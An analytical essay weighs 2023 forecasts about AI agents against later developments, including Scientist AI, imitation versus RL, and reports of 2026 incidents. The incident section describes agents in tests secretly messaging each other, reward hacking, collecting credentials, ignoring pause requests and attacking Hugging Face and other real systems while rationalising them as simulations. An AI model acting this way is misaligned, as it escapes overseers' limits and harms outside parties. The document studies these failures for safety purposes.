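In the thread under *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, a commenter reasoned that the first agents would have an incentive to stop other agents from emerging and would be smart enough to do it, for example by taking over the internet or manipulating people. The thread also contains a more hopeful version, in which the first human-level AIs are fewer and smarter than human researchers and care about alignment as much as people do. If so, they should find it easier to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem.

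Agency arrived gradually, which undermines the forecast's assumption that the first agents will be far more capable than anyone who might resist them. The agents of March 2023 could complete four-minute programming tasks and could not have stopped anyone from building a rival. The assumption would be plausible if agency had arrived suddenly in a model that was already better than people at everything else.

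The first developer would also need a long lead. But many companies knew how to pretrain a good predictor, and the methods for turning one into an agent spread quickly. In METR's estimates, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 within four months of GPT-5's release.

Models are also easy to copy. One reply in the thread pointed out that a single model can play any character it is prompted to play, so it would be easy to create more distinct AIs, and the people prompting them would have to coordinate too. That prediction is much closer to what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments that July.

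The incentive to stop rivals is harder to rule out. A standard argument in AI safety is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable agent will tend to seek both. An agent with a lasting goal and plenty of power might therefore gain from preventing another company from training a model, though an assistant that books one trip to Vienna would not. The forecast was wrong about the first agents but could still be right about much stronger ones.

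### How much ability an agent inherits

The forecast relied on an "intelligence overhang", the thread's term for the idea that if agency lags for long enough, the first system able to act on its own will be significantly more intelligent than people.

The person who raised the possibility doubted it, reasoning that people are only just smart enough to have built a technological civilisation, so an AI need not be smarter than people to build a dangerous successor. The first agents would already be faster and more knowledgeable than people, and might become dangerous before they were smarter than the best researchers.

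A related argument is that language models already have planning ability that a future agent could use. People once expected early agents to plan badly and so have about as much influence as an ordinary person. An agent that can get plans from an LLM skips that harmless stage. The argument leads to the odd recommendation to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive before more planning ability is available to them.

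Language models went through a harmless stage even though they could already plan. In 2023, GPT-4 could write a sensible plan, but agents built on it completed only about 14 per cent of WebArena's tasks. Using a planner well is a separate skill, and an agent can get the right answer from one and still do something else.

The rapid progress since 2024 looks like an overhang being used up, because RL brought out abilities that models already had from pretraining. One way to estimate what remains is to compare performance on tasks that developers have trained on heavily with performance on messier ones, and assume that better training could close the gap. By the rough estimates given earlier, performance on real work at OpenAI was about a year behind performance on METR's tidier tasks. The remaining overhang would then be worth about a year of progress, or less if messy work is inherently harder.

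A subtler objection to the overhang, also from the thread, is that although an LLM predicts text far better than any person can, the characters it plays can't. When a model plays a travel agent, its network calculates probabilities for tens of thousands of possible next tokens, drawing on everything it has read. The travel agent can't look up those probabilities or set the network to work on another problem, so giving it agency doesn't make it superintelligent. The person who raised this objection still expected slightly superhuman agents that would rush to build successors without solving alignment.

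The objection allowed one exception, in which the network itself learns to deliberate in its internal activations instead of in written text. Its author thought a slightly different way of pretraining a giant model might be enough for this, and put the chance of human-level AI within a year at about 25 per cent. That year ended in March 2024 without human-level AI. Models learned to deliberate mainly in writing, so investigators could later read much of the agents' reasoning. But RL blurs the distinction between character and network, because it reinforces whatever steps succeed, whether or not a human-like character would have written them.

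Agency could even arrive before some kinds of intelligence. In the comments on *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (Herd, 2025), Vladimir_Nesov suggests that reliable tool use might be enough for an AI to keep improving AI by established engineering methods, even if it can't come up with important new ideas. But without such ideas, human-led research might still be faster. This describes 2026 better than the overhang does, since OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's newest models.

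### Why tools tend to become agents

Developers could avoid these dangers by building only tools. A tool AI works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent AI carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it lists routes but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates GPT-3, the writer Gwern argues that people won't be content with tools for long.

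Part of the argument is economic. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the job by a factor of at most

1 / h

If a human trader causes half the delay in an automated trading system, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed. If the traveller to Vienna had to approve each of her assistant's 300 steps, at ten seconds each, the approvals would take her 50 minutes, and the assistant might save her no time.

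The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose between the programs' suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also expects agents to become better than tools at prediction itself. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For example, a trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed design would need. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

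The economic argument has held up well. Companies began selling agents as soon as they worked, and customers gave the agents access to email and code. The argument about prediction has a more mixed record, because LLMs got most of their knowledge from text they did not help choose. Gwern allows for this, calling RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers have largely divided training this way, using pretraining for knowledge and RL for control.

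The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent can always choose not to act. This is true of the best possible agent, but a real one has to learn when not to act, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at that.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio leads the main effort to build a strong predictor that never becomes an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this predictor Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories that explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for scientific research, to check the actions that agents propose, and to study how to build more advanced AI safely.

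Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the theory. Given a question y in a context x, the predictor Q should approximate

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where D is a fixed dataset and P is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from it.

An ordinary LLM learns to continue text, whereas Scientist AI's predictor has to explain it. Suppose a hotel claims on its website to be ten minutes from the centre. An LLM trained on that page becomes more likely to write the same thing in a similar context. The dataset for Scientist AI would instead record that the hotel made this claim, and the predictor would estimate how likely it is to be true, given that hotels have a reason to exaggerate.

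The predictor's training also must not depend on what happens after it answers. A chatbot rewarded whenever somebody books a room may learn to praise bad hotels. Scientist AI's training includes no such reward, so it doesn't favour answers that change people's behaviour.

Separate code decides whether to release an answer, using the predictor's own estimates of harm. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld > α

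where α is a limit that people set. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of some disaster from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the difference is about 2.3, so a limit of 2 would block it.

The paper's main theorem is that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past this check and cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. If it had to do so on 20 questions, with an independent one in ten chance of error on each, the probability of all 20 errors would be 10⁻²⁰. The argument therefore holds only if nothing in training pushes the errors in the same direction. Rewarding answers for their effects could do that, which is why Bengio and his colleagues forbid it.

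The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or deliberate misuse. Nobody has yet built the system it describes, and the paper states what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method for it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that the project's proponents have not thought through what would follow if it succeeded, and that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

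Gwern's economic argument also still applies. A company with an excellent, honest predictor would be under pressure to connect it to something that acts, and the theorem wouldn't protect against that. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, says that LawZero is currently researching how to extend the system to agents. Any agency would then be in separate code that people can inspect, much as in the 2023 proposal for a wrapper around an LLM. So Scientist AI is more a way to supervise agents than an alternative to them, and it helps only if developers choose to use it.

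### Is imitation safer than reinforcement learning?

In 2023 some people hoped that agents would be ordinary programs that called an LLM for one small step at a time, so that anyone could read the plan. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* instead expected developers to train whole agents by RL in complicated environments. Developers largely did this. Whether it made agents more dangerous depends on what RL does to a model that has learned by imitation.

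Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that imitation is the main reason today's models are fairly well behaved. People who are nice in internet text usually stay nice when circumstances change, so the niceness a model copies from them mostly persists too. An AI that learned only by RL could learn how people behave by watching them, but it would have no reason to be nice itself unless its reward gave it one.

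Suppose that, of 100 tendencies a model has after pretraining, 60 are reliably nice, 5 are nice only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 35 are rude or incoherent. Training on human approval removes most of the 35, but it can't separate the 60 from the 5, because they look the same to whoever is judging. RL with verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to favour the 5 treacherous tendencies. He compares the trade-off to an exchange rate, since developers gain competence but lose trustworthiness. Better training environments would reduce how much trustworthiness is lost for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether the loss could ever fall to zero.

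Bengio's 2025 paper expresses less confidence that imitation is safe. People deceive one another and try to stay alive, and a model can copy these habits along with the good ones. Ordinary human flaws could be a serious danger in a system that runs as thousands of fast copies. Byrnes himself notes that models don't always generalise as people would, citing the threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

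Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes how sharp the break between the two kinds of AI would be. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he accepts that an LLM and a system like MuZero can differ greatly for alignment. But he expects developers to move between them gradually, for example by using an LLM as part of a MuZero-like system. He also thinks many safety methods, such as studying a model's internal workings, would carry over.

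### What happened when tests reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. There was too much material for people to read, so its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

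The agents were bad at giving up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already obtained the expected answers by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days on attacks that couldn't raise their scores.

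Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the agents' behavior as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its reward in a way the developers never intended. OpenAI found signs of this in the main model's training, when agents in one RL run increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a program but instead broke into the original, copied it and received a reward.

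OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams using a tool it provides. It believes that agents without the tool generalised from this training and improvised their own ways to communicate. This is a clear example of transfer, although OpenAI inferred it after the fact and didn't test it in a controlled experiment.

The incident is relevant to the 2023 argument because agents used skills learned in artificial environments to attack live systems. For this kind of work, training had carried over to the real world, which was the condition the commenter found frightening. The skills didn't have to carry over very far, since a company's server is much like the computers in the test, so the attack is little evidence that the same agents could run a business. The agents' habits seem to have spread further than their skills, from looking for hidden files in a training task to entering another company's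 network.

It also gives some evidence about whether agents will try to stop their rivals. The agents mostly treated each other as partners, dividing up work and sharing discoveries, though some got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of agents' tendency to seek resources whatever their goal, but here it led to cooperation.

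Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each case involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goal beyond the assigned task.

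Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that it was not, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, although in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

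A model that has practised mostly in artificial worlds might well learn to treat every world as artificial. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared during RL but didn't become more common as training went on. Adding environments that reward good conduct reduced the bias on a separate test.

The two companies' findings support only part of Byrnes's argument. RL strengthened bad habits at OpenAI, where faulty environments rewarded them, but it seems to have weakened one at Anthropic when the developers rewarded better behaviour. RL's effect on a model's behaviour evidently depends heavily on the environments. But Byrnes mainly fears a model that behaves well only until it would gain from betrayal, and a fall in visible misbehaviour can't rule that out.

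Testing for such problems raises the question of transfer again. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour in the simulation may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do to a real company. Anthropic's earlier tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones and find out how training and deployment produced the motives behind them.
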